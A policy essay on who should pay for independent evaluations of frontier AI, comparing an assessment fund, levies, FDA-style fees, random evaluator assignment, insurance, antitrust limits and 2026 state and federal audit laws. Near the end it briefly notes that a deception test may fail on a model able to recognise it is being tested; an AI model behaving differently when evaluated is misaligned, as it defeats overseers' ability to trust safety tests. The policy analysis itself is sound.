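Putting an intermediary between a company and its evaluator is one way to take the choice away from the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund for this purpose. Each leading company would pay the fund a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the average audit fee of a large American company. Donors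 could also contribute.

The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and supply the first money, possibly by enlarging its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for evaluators, such as a record of finding faults in models and good security of their own, and keep a list of approved methods that it could update as the technology changed. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who could work with any one company only for a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

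The companies might still end up running the fund. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management because the Meridian Institute ran it at first. But Meridian had already announced that it was closing when their article appeared in July 2025, and the companies' own association took over. A fund would protect the evaluator from the pressure of possibly losing a company's money, but the fund's board would face that pressure instead, even if it included no company employees. If four companies each paid $20 million and one left, the fund would lose a quarter of its income.

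The fund's rules could make leaving slow and expensive. Members could sign up for five years, pay two years in advance, and forfeit that money if they left early. The board would then have time to replace a departing member's share and less reason to fear making an unpopular choice of evaluator. But the rules couldn't make a company join, and a company that stayed out could still use any better testing methods the fund paid for.

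### One contribution, from company to report

Suppose a company spends $40 billion on computing for general-purpose AI, so it owes the fund $20 million. Koivula and Tlaie leave many practical details open, and the ones in this example are invented.

1. In January the company's financial auditor confirms the spending figure, and the company pays. Three rivals pay $60 million between them, which gives the fund $80 million.
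2. The fund sets aside $12 million for running costs and for repeating a sample of tests. That leaves $68 million, enough for about 22 evaluations at $3 million each.
3. In March the company tells the fund that it will have a new model ready in June. The fund removes from its list any evaluator that has recently worked for the company, and draws one of the others to test the model for deception.
4. The fund signs a $3 million contract with the evaluator and pays in instalments that don't depend on the findings. The evaluator registers its planned tests.
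5. In June the company opens the model to the evaluator on terms it accepted when it joined. The evaluator also asks for some training records, and the company refuses.
6. The evaluator sends the company a draft. The company has two weeks to point out mistakes and request redactions, and a panel appointed by the fund settles any disputes.
7. In August the evaluator publishes its report, including the refusal. The company dislikes the report, but its next bill will depend on its spending, and the fund will choose its next evaluator.

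The company can influence this report through its control over the training records in the fifth step and, to a lesser extent, through the redactions in the sixth, but not through its money. A company could pay its $20 million on time every year and still show evaluators very little. Brundage and colleagues point out that other kinds of auditing use compulsory audits, standard terms and a regulator to make auditors less dependent on the company's goodwill.

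The fund could expel a company that refused access, but that would only save the company money. A law could do more. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, if an evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the job properly, a government agency could fine the developer or forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem. The agency might have to go to court first, as a safeguard against overreach. Under such a rule, a company that refused to share the training records could be barred from launching a product.

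### A levy: the fee that pays for America's audit regulator

A levy is a charge that the law reserves for a stated purpose. It is compulsory, so a company can't avoid it by leaving a voluntary group. Since the Enron scandal, the United States has used a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that inspects audit firms.

The PCAOB draws up its own budget, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator, has to approve both the budget and the fee. The process for 2026 took ten months, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The PCAOB sent an outline in March 2025, received the SEC's comments in November, adopted a budget in December and got approval on 22 January. The budget was $362.1 million, and the fee was $306 million. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026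 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) reports that listed companies would pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers the rest.

Each listed company pays in proportion to its market value, though companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company with 2 per cent of the total value would owe $5.6 million for 2026. Refusing to pay breaks securities law under the rules described in FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding*, and can lead to civil or criminal penalties. The rules also restrict auditors from giving a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that hasn't paid.

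This system gives individual companies no financial hold over the inspectors, but it gives politicians a strong one. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB through a budget bill. They failed because the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the plan didn't belong in that kind of bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Plan to Ax US Audit Board Fails With Senate Parliamentarian* (2025). The following month the board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025) quotes the email to staff). The board's 2026 budget was 9.4 per cent smaller than its 2025 budget. For 2027 the board has approved $350 million, but the SEC had not yet consented in late November, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m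 budget for 2027*. That would be about 12 per cent less than in 2025.

The White House also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although companies fund it. In 2026 the board had to hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of its budget, until the following year.

There was a case for cutting the budget. Atkins said the fee works like a tax on listed companies, and an organisation with a compulsory income has little reason to economise. The 2026 budget cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent, so there was some room for savings. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August a plan to close the board's Office of the Investor Advocate. That plan is harder to defend, because audits are supposed to protect investors.

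Companies could also influence a levy-funded body through the people who run it. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at the audit firm EY and was the lead partner for several of its largest clients, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). To limit this risk, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows only two of the five members to be accountants, and an accountant who chairs the board must have stopped practising at least five years earlier. Logothetis retired in 2019. A law on AI evaluation could include similar rules, though it might be hard to find experts on frontier models who have been away from the industry for five years and still understand the latest ones.

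A legislature could protect an AI levy from yearly political fights by writing the rate into law. The income would then grow with the industry, but nobody would have a regular occasion to look for waste. A budget set for three or four years would be a reasonable compromise.

The PCAOB's fee pays for inspections of auditors, while listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. The fee therefore shows that a government can collect money for oversight from thousands of unwilling companies, but not how auditors would behave if a levy also paid for the audits. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to check the quality of AI audits. Because there are only a few frontier AI companies, a levy could pay for both the evaluations and the checks on their quality.

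### Fees: how drug companies pay the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States, does its own reviews and charges companies for them. Congress introduced the charges in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when reviews were slow and the agency was short of staff. In the 2025 financial year, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, and about $400,000 a year for each approved product. Fees from all the industries the FDA regulates provide nearly half of its budget.

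A company can't choose who reviews its drug, and it doesn't get its fee back if the FDA rejects the drug. The fees also achieved their main purpose of speeding up approvals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the typical approval time for new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

No single company can threaten the FDA's income, but the industry has influence as a group. The fee law expires every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the companies over what the fees will buy, including deadlines for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some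 of the data, and the researchers corrected it but stood by their main finding. For its first ten years, the law also stopped the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale.

An AI regulator that negotiated its fees in this way might promise to finish its tests within a month of receiving each new model, and have no money left to study the models people were already using. But a legislature could set the fee and leave the timetable to the regulator. It could also copy another part of the drug law, which lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps up its own funding, so that companies' money adds to taxpayers' money instead of replacing it. Without fees, a regulator may have too few staff, which can also lead it to miss dangers or delay useful products.

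The FDA rarely has to worry about companies refusing access, because they can't sell a drug until the FDA has seen the evidence. An AI regulator without that power would find it awkward to collect a fee for each model. If a new model cost its developer $4 million in fees and an update cost nothing, developers would label many new models as updates. Charging each developer an annual fee would avoid disputes over which models are new.

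### Choosing evaluators at random

The Gujarat experiment combined a central pool with random assignment, and Anthropic suggests something similar for AI in its framework. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator who will ask the least and judge most generously. To prevent this, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

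Suppose that three evaluators can test for deception and one of them is lenient. A company that can choose will hire the lenient one every year. If the fund draws one at random instead, the company has a one in three chance of getting the lenient evaluator, and a one in 27 chance of getting it three years in a row. If the fund draws two evaluators each time, the company always faces at least one strict evaluator. Evaluators also have less reason to be lenient, because leniency no longer brings in business.

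The problem with this idea is that a draw might realistically have only three candidates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20 staff. Most of these organisations concentrate on one subject, and removing evaluators with conflicts of interest would shrink the list further. If two of the three deception specialists were excluded because they had recently worked for the company, only one would be left to draw.

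Several organisations could competently judge whether a company's risk report supports its conclusions, even if only one could repeat the laboratory tests behind it. A fund could therefore begin by selecting who reviews risk reports and gives second opinions, and let companies keep their usual specialists for the original tests. A steady income from a fund or levy should also encourage new evaluators to set up, although training their staff would take longer than raising the money.

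Companies might object to admitting a stranger who has just come from a rival's offices. A fund could let a company reject a name if it gives a reason the fund finds good enough. This would be safer than letting each company reject one name without giving a reason, because with only three names on the list, a company would use that right to remove the toughest person.

### Compulsory insurance

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. The association was the beginning of TÜV, a system of inspection bodies that now covers cars and medical devices. Because it insured the boilers it inspected, it had a good reason to inspect them properly.

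The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies this reasoning to AI. It proposes that the law require liability insurance, as an alternative to bills under which developers would typically choose and pay private verifiers. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would have to find out how dangerous the developer's models were. Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $10 billion, and its evaluators put the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 a year. The insurer would charge about $10 million, plus its costs and profit. If the evaluators had missed a fault that made the real chance one in 100, the insurer would take on $100 million of expected losses for that $10 million, so it has a strong incentive to hire evaluators who find faults.

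An insurer may also pay for safety work that benefits everybody. Another essay from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, but the owner ignores the neighbours' benefit when deciding what to spend. A company that insures the whole street takes that benefit into account. In the earlier example, four AI companies that relied on the same research spent only $1.1 billion on it. A single insurer that covered all their losses would want to spend the full $2.5 billion, but four insurers with one client each would have no reason to spend more than $1.1 billion.

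Insurers themselves doubt that they can price AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission from governments to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said that people see the technology as too much of a "black box". Everyday mistakes like these at least produce some claims to study, but AI catastrophes have produced none. If one expert thinks the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is one in 10,000 and another thinks it is one in 100, the fair yearly premium is $1 million by the first estimate and $100 million by the second.

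An insurer could also charge too little for years without anyone noticing. If the real risk of a claim is 1 per cent a year, the insurer has a 90 per cent chance of going a decade without one. Developers would prefer the cheapest insurer, and its managers could collect bonuses for ten years before anyone discovered the mistake.

Investors could take on some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators make developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. If a disaster of a kind defined in advance happens, the investors lose their money. The interest rate would reflect the opinions of many investors, who could be wrong, but the money would still be available when victims needed it.

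AI companies could also insure one another. Many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, even though the firms compete fiercely and could buy insurance elsewhere (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The members of an AI mutual would understand the technology and would lose money if they were too lenient with a careless member. But they would also choose the inspectors, so the public would have to trust the industry as a group.

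Private insurance has the same limit as liability, because an insurer that has promised $10 billion loses no more than that in a $900 billion disaster. Trout (2024) therefore proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk. The government could charge for a risk that no private insurer could cover, because the fee is mainly meant to make developers more careful. It would still have to estimate the risk, which Trout proposes doing by surveying experts, including those at the companies, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

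Trout also proposes a way to spend the fees on safety research that would use the companies' knowledge without letting any one of them control the money. Companies would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the fees would top up each project to a total set by a formula called quadratic financing, which adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. A project with $4 million from one company would get no top-up, because the square of the square root of 4 is 4. A project with $1 million from each of four companies would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² million dollars, or $16 million, of which $12 million would come from the fees. The formula therefore strongly favours research that several companies want. Companies could defeat it by secretly agreeing to back one another's preferred projects, so somebody would have to watch for that.

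### Can rivals legally pay into the same fund?

American competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, without asking whether they did any good. They usually judge joint research more leniently, weighing its benefits against any harm to competition.

A fund that buys safety tests would probably fall into the second category, but its members could still get into legal trouble. If they saw one another's contributions, they could work out how much each was spending on AI. They might also agree to recover the cost by adding the same surcharge to their customers' bills, or refuse as a group to work with an evaluator who had criticised them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists price fixing and the exchange of sensitive information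 among the main legal risks of cooperation between labs, and warns that the mere possibility of a legal case may put companies off cooperating.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't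 think it needed to wait for an exemption.

The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together for safety, as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’* explains. They don't object to a company doing so by itself. A fund that only paid for tests would give them little to complain about, because every member could still release its models whenever it liked. They would have a stronger argument if the members also promised one another not to release a model until the fund's evaluator had finished testing it.

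Companies have less official guidance on this than they used to. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the lack of a replacement and asks for clear protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from uncertainty goes unseen, because companies narrow, delay or abandon projects before anyone can challenge them.

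A well-designed fund can avoid most of these dangers. An independent administrator could collect each company's spending figures without showing them to the other members, choose the evaluators, and let each company set its own prices. Koivula and Tlaie recommend an independent nonprofit partly for this reason. A 1984 law also helps joint research ventures that notify the government. Courts must weigh the ventures' benefits, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple. Shared alignment research should qualify for this protection more easily than tests of each member's own products.

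A levy would raise little antitrust concern, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. They could also campaign for the levy together, since American courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government.

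## What do laws and official agreements say about who pays?

None of the main laws and agreements on AI evaluation creates a levy or a common fund. Some don't mention payment, and the rest let the company pay its assessor directly.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | What the assessor checks | Who selects the assessor? | Who pays? | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
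| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law and with the company's own safety framework | The company | The company | None |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Companies that volunteer | Risks of an AI system or model | The company | The company, at market rates | No specific rule |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by January 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Internal controls | The company | Left to the two sides; auditors pay to register | Covers only auditors' staff who report wrongdoing |
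| Connecticut pilot | Law; runs from July 2027 to June 2030 | Companies that volunteer | Standards that the verifier proposes and the state approves | The company | Not specified | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | "Very large" frontier developers | Whether safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk | The company, from licensed verifiers | The company | None in the published summaries |
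| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Signatories with the most capable models | Systemic risks | The company | Not specified; some free model access | A promise not to retaliate against some testers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Six companies | Not yet settled in detail | The company | The company, presumably | None announced |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

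In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require a yearly outside audit of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million the year before. From January 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check their compliance. The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, defined as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

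Under the Act, the company chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it owns shares. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether Anthropic could hire Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. The term could cover only shares and loans, or it could also cover a joint business.

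The Act requires a company to hire an auditor every year, but nothing in it stops the company from switching auditors because it disliked the last report. American listed companies that change their financial auditor must promptly tell investors and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule in Illinois would have cost very little and made a suspicious dismissal visible.

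The auditor is formally entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company can make it read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions and must explain what kind of information it removed and why. State officials have a right to see only the redacted report. The auditor has no stated right to object publicly to a redaction, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

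From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the fee at each developer's share of the state's cost of administering the law. Of the seven measures, this comes closest to a levy, but it pays for officials rather than auditors.

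The same version capped the penalty for skipping an audit at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of revenue. For the largest labs, the penalty would probably be less than the cost of a thorough audit, so bad publicity and a lawsuit from the state's attorney general are likely to be stronger deterrents. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which would require them to pay for audits but let them choose whom to pay.

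### From "regulatory markets" to licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a more ambitious system. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.
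2. Private regulators apply for a licence to check whether AI companies achieve that outcome.
3. Each company must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. The government monitors the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that does poor work.

The Institute for Law & AI summarises the case for this approach. Legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and rules set in advance soon go out of date. Private regulators would be closer to the technology and would have to compete for business, which should push them to improve their methods. They could also compete by being lenient, which government licensing is supposed to prevent.

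Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version called "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned this into model legislation and prefers to call the private regulators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version gave certified developers an advantage in injury lawsuits. The court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This protection could have been worth a lot of money to developers and would have given them a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, but the legislature removed it.

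Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's essay describes the bill as having failed, which is true only of the early version. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary scheme, so no developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says the scheme takes effect on 1 January. If a developer ends up in court, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

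California's law explicitly allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The state must also consider whether the IVO is free from "operational or management dependence" on the company. Anthropic's own standard for evaluators also rules out financial dependence, so it is stricter than California's law on this point.

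The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, and it could make them stricter. For example, it could refuse to designate an IVO that gets more than a quarter of its income from one developer, or require contracts that last several years. Such rules would have a reasonable basis, because the law requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement. IVOs will also have to report every year any funding changes that bear on their independence.

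Newsom signed a companion law the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors, due by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors can sell audits of compliance with state law. Auditors will pay annual fees to cover the cost of the register. They can't take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

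The legislature weakened one of the register's safeguards. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version stops them only from seeking or accepting such a job while the audit is under way, so an auditor could apply to the company the day after signing the report. This matters in AI because labs pay much more than nonprofits, and an auditor who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to please it, whoever pays for the audit.

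California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits and then dropped the idea. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several bills that contained them at some stage, including the state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, but none had become law with the requirement intact. Business groups had complained that AI auditors had no common standards and could not be held accountable for misconduct. The committee took these complaints as a sign that the state first needed to settle who could carry out audits. MLex (2026) likewise expects the two new laws to lay the groundwork for later audit requirements. If those requirements follow, the payment rules California has just adopted for volunteers may end up applying to everyone.

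Connecticut is trying out IVOs on a smaller scale under a law it enacted in May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The section covers AI models in general, not just frontier models, and does not specify who pays. The department must run the pilot within its existing budget, so the IVOs will presumably charge the companies.

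A company has some reason to volunteer, because it can use its verification as evidence if a private person sues it for injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for. It can't use the verification against the state. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

Connecticut can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and that harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The rule is sensible for common failures, such as chatbots leaking personal data, because careless IVOs will soon have bad records. It is much less useful for catastrophes, which are too rare to expose a careless IVO within three years.

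The federal FRONTIER Act would make IVOs compulsory for the biggest companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). BillTrack50 explains that licensed IVOs would continually assess whether "very large frontier developers" had adequate protections against catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO's warning could therefore have serious consequences for a company. This is valuable, but it also gives the company more reason to want a friendly IVO.

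Under Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft from June, a federal centre would set rules on IVOs' qualifications and conflicts of interest, review their findings, and suspend or revoke licences. Developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to staff and unredacted records.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. If a later Congress passed the same text, the law would override new state rules on AI auditing, probably including the compulsory audits in Illinois.

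### Voluntary promises in Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while few people do this work.

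The company finds the evaluator, and the code doesn't create a fund to pay for the evaluation. Signatories also promise some evaluators free access to study a model after its release, a form of in-kind support. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. This promise is the closest any of the seven measures comes to protecting evaluators from dismissal. It would prevent a company from cutting off a critic's account in revenge, but it wouldn't oblige the company to hire the critic again.

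The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. On 3 December Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls. The companies could reasonably start with auditors who know the technology and add detail later. But a company that chooses its auditor before the standards are set may choose one that expects little of it, and that auditor may then help set what counts as normal.

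The accord's deadline comes a year before the first audits in Illinois. If the companies keep their promise, the accord could affect the market more than any of the laws, because the contracts they sign this month will be the models for later ones.

### Can a licence keep a paid verifier honest?

The Institute for Law & AI thinks independent verification organisation (IVO) schemes have a serious design flaw. Under the schemes it examined, developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, which would give IVOs a financial reason to set lower standards than the public would want. The Institute prefers compulsory liability insurance.

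Fathom answers that the government would supervise the IVOs. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom argues that the bill holds AI companies and IVOs to the same public standard and lets the government revoke an IVO's licence if its work proves unreliable. A company could still shop around, but only among IVOs the government had approved. Fathom wrote the model legislation, so it isn't neutral. But a licence does set a minimum standard, which Anthropic's contract with Accenture, for example, doesn't have to meet.

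How well a licence works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient IVO. An IVO that would lose every client along with its licence faces the same trade-off as any other paid inspector. If honesty would lose it one of four equal clients, it gains by being honest only if the chance of getting caught for leniency is above 25 per cent. A longer licence wouldn't change this threshold, because it would increase what the IVO loses with one client and what it loses with all four in the same proportion.

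The government could raise that chance by repeating some of the IVO's assessments at random. If the repeats always exposed a lenient verdict, repeating 20 per cent of assessments would be enough to deter an IVO with six clients, but not one with four. Adding a fine would help deter the smaller IVO. Deterring an IVO with a single frontier client would take an even larger fine, and an IVO could realistically have only one if five IVOs share five or six large labs.

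Gujarat's pollution auditors also risked losing their licences, and many filed false reports anyway because hardly anyone checked. None of the American laws passed in 2026 requires the state to repeat a sample of AI assessments. The federal discussion draft was more promising because it would have had the licensing centre do some evaluations itself, which would have given it staff who could recognise a bad assessment. Fathom's reply is persuasive only if the government has such staff and uses them to check assessments.

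Licensing also doesn't protect an honest IVO from losing a client for being strict, although it does let a government revoke the licence of one that is too lenient. A rule against dismissal without good cause, or a fixed three-year contract, would address that problem directly. So would having the government choose which licensed IVO each company gets. Hadfield's system could allow this with only a small change to the third step, but it would lose some of the competition between IVOs.

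### What the money would buy

None of the seven measures requires an AI company to pay for alignment research. They cover checks on a company's models or its compliance with rules, rather than research into how to make models safe.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to test every new model for deception with a particular method, and to delay the release of any model that scores above 5. If a model scores 3, an auditor in Illinois can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and followed its own rule. But the method may not work on a model that can recognise the test. Somebody has to discover that weakness and invent a better method, and the Act doesn't require the company or the auditor to pay for that work.

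An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have the broader task of judging whether the company's protections were adequate. If it found the deception test useless, the company would have a reason to fund something better. A strict standard can therefore create demand for research, but it can't guarantee that anyone will know how to build a better test by the deadline.

IVOs might also do some research to win clients. In Connecticut, they must propose ways of measuring risk before the state will approve them. But an IVO that pays to develop a new method will want to keep it from its rivals. California requires IVOs to give the state summaries of their methods each year, but lets them remove trade secrets. This is a reasonable compromise for auditors, though it makes the summaries a poor substitute for published research.

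The charges on companies and auditors don't fund outside safety research either. In the earlier Illinois text, the developers' fee covers the cost of administering the Act, and penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's court settlements. California's registration fees pay for the register. Neither of California's new laws funds new organisations that want to become evaluators, although the California committee notes that Anthropic has asked governments to do this.

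Compulsory audits could take people away from research for a while. If six companies each needed ten specialists, the audits would occupy 60 people from a field of a few hundred. The loss should be smaller if accountants do the routine work of checking records and controls. California seems to expect this, since it exempts licensed accountants from some of the register's requirements.

Illinois will have a list of large developers and a way to charge each of them an annual fee, which a legislature could build on if it wanted companies to fund research. It would need to widen the purpose of the fee, choose an amount, and find an independent body to spend the money.

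## How much should AI companies contribute?

A legislature that wanted AI companies to fund outside safety work would have to decide how much they should pay. It could base the amount on a share of the companies' research spending, the cost of the safety work, or the estimated value of the reduction in risk. The resulting figures range from about $26 million a year, for a modest programme of evaluations, to several trillion dollars.

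### A share of research spending

The best-known proposal is that big technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). The work they list includes testing whether a model would use its dangerous abilities, and building defences against cyberattacks, biological threats and large influence campaigns. They justified the share by how much is at stake, without estimating what the work would cost, and said that nobody knows whether technical research can solve the problems in time.

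A company could meet this target with its own staff and give outsiders nothing. But the proposal shows how far current practice is from one view of adequate spending. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. A third of that is $3.25 billion, or about $6.5 billion a year at that rate. This is more than six times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

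The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing did not disclose its spending on safety research. Investors have therefore learned little about how close the company is to a third. Anthropic did warn in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that the returns on safety investments were unclear.

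Anthropic estimates that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls this conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Soni reports it as the share of AI-run research that went to safety, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all the computing that went to AI-run research.

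*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, that was about $360 million. A third would have been almost $2 billion.

A company could close much of that gap by relabelling work it already does. Suppose it spends $6 of every $100 on pure safety research and $30 on work that makes models both safer and more useful, such as training them to follow instructions. If it counts both as safety, its reported share rises from 6 to 36 per cent. A regulator would need a strict definition to prevent this, but researchers disagree about where alignment ends and product development begins.

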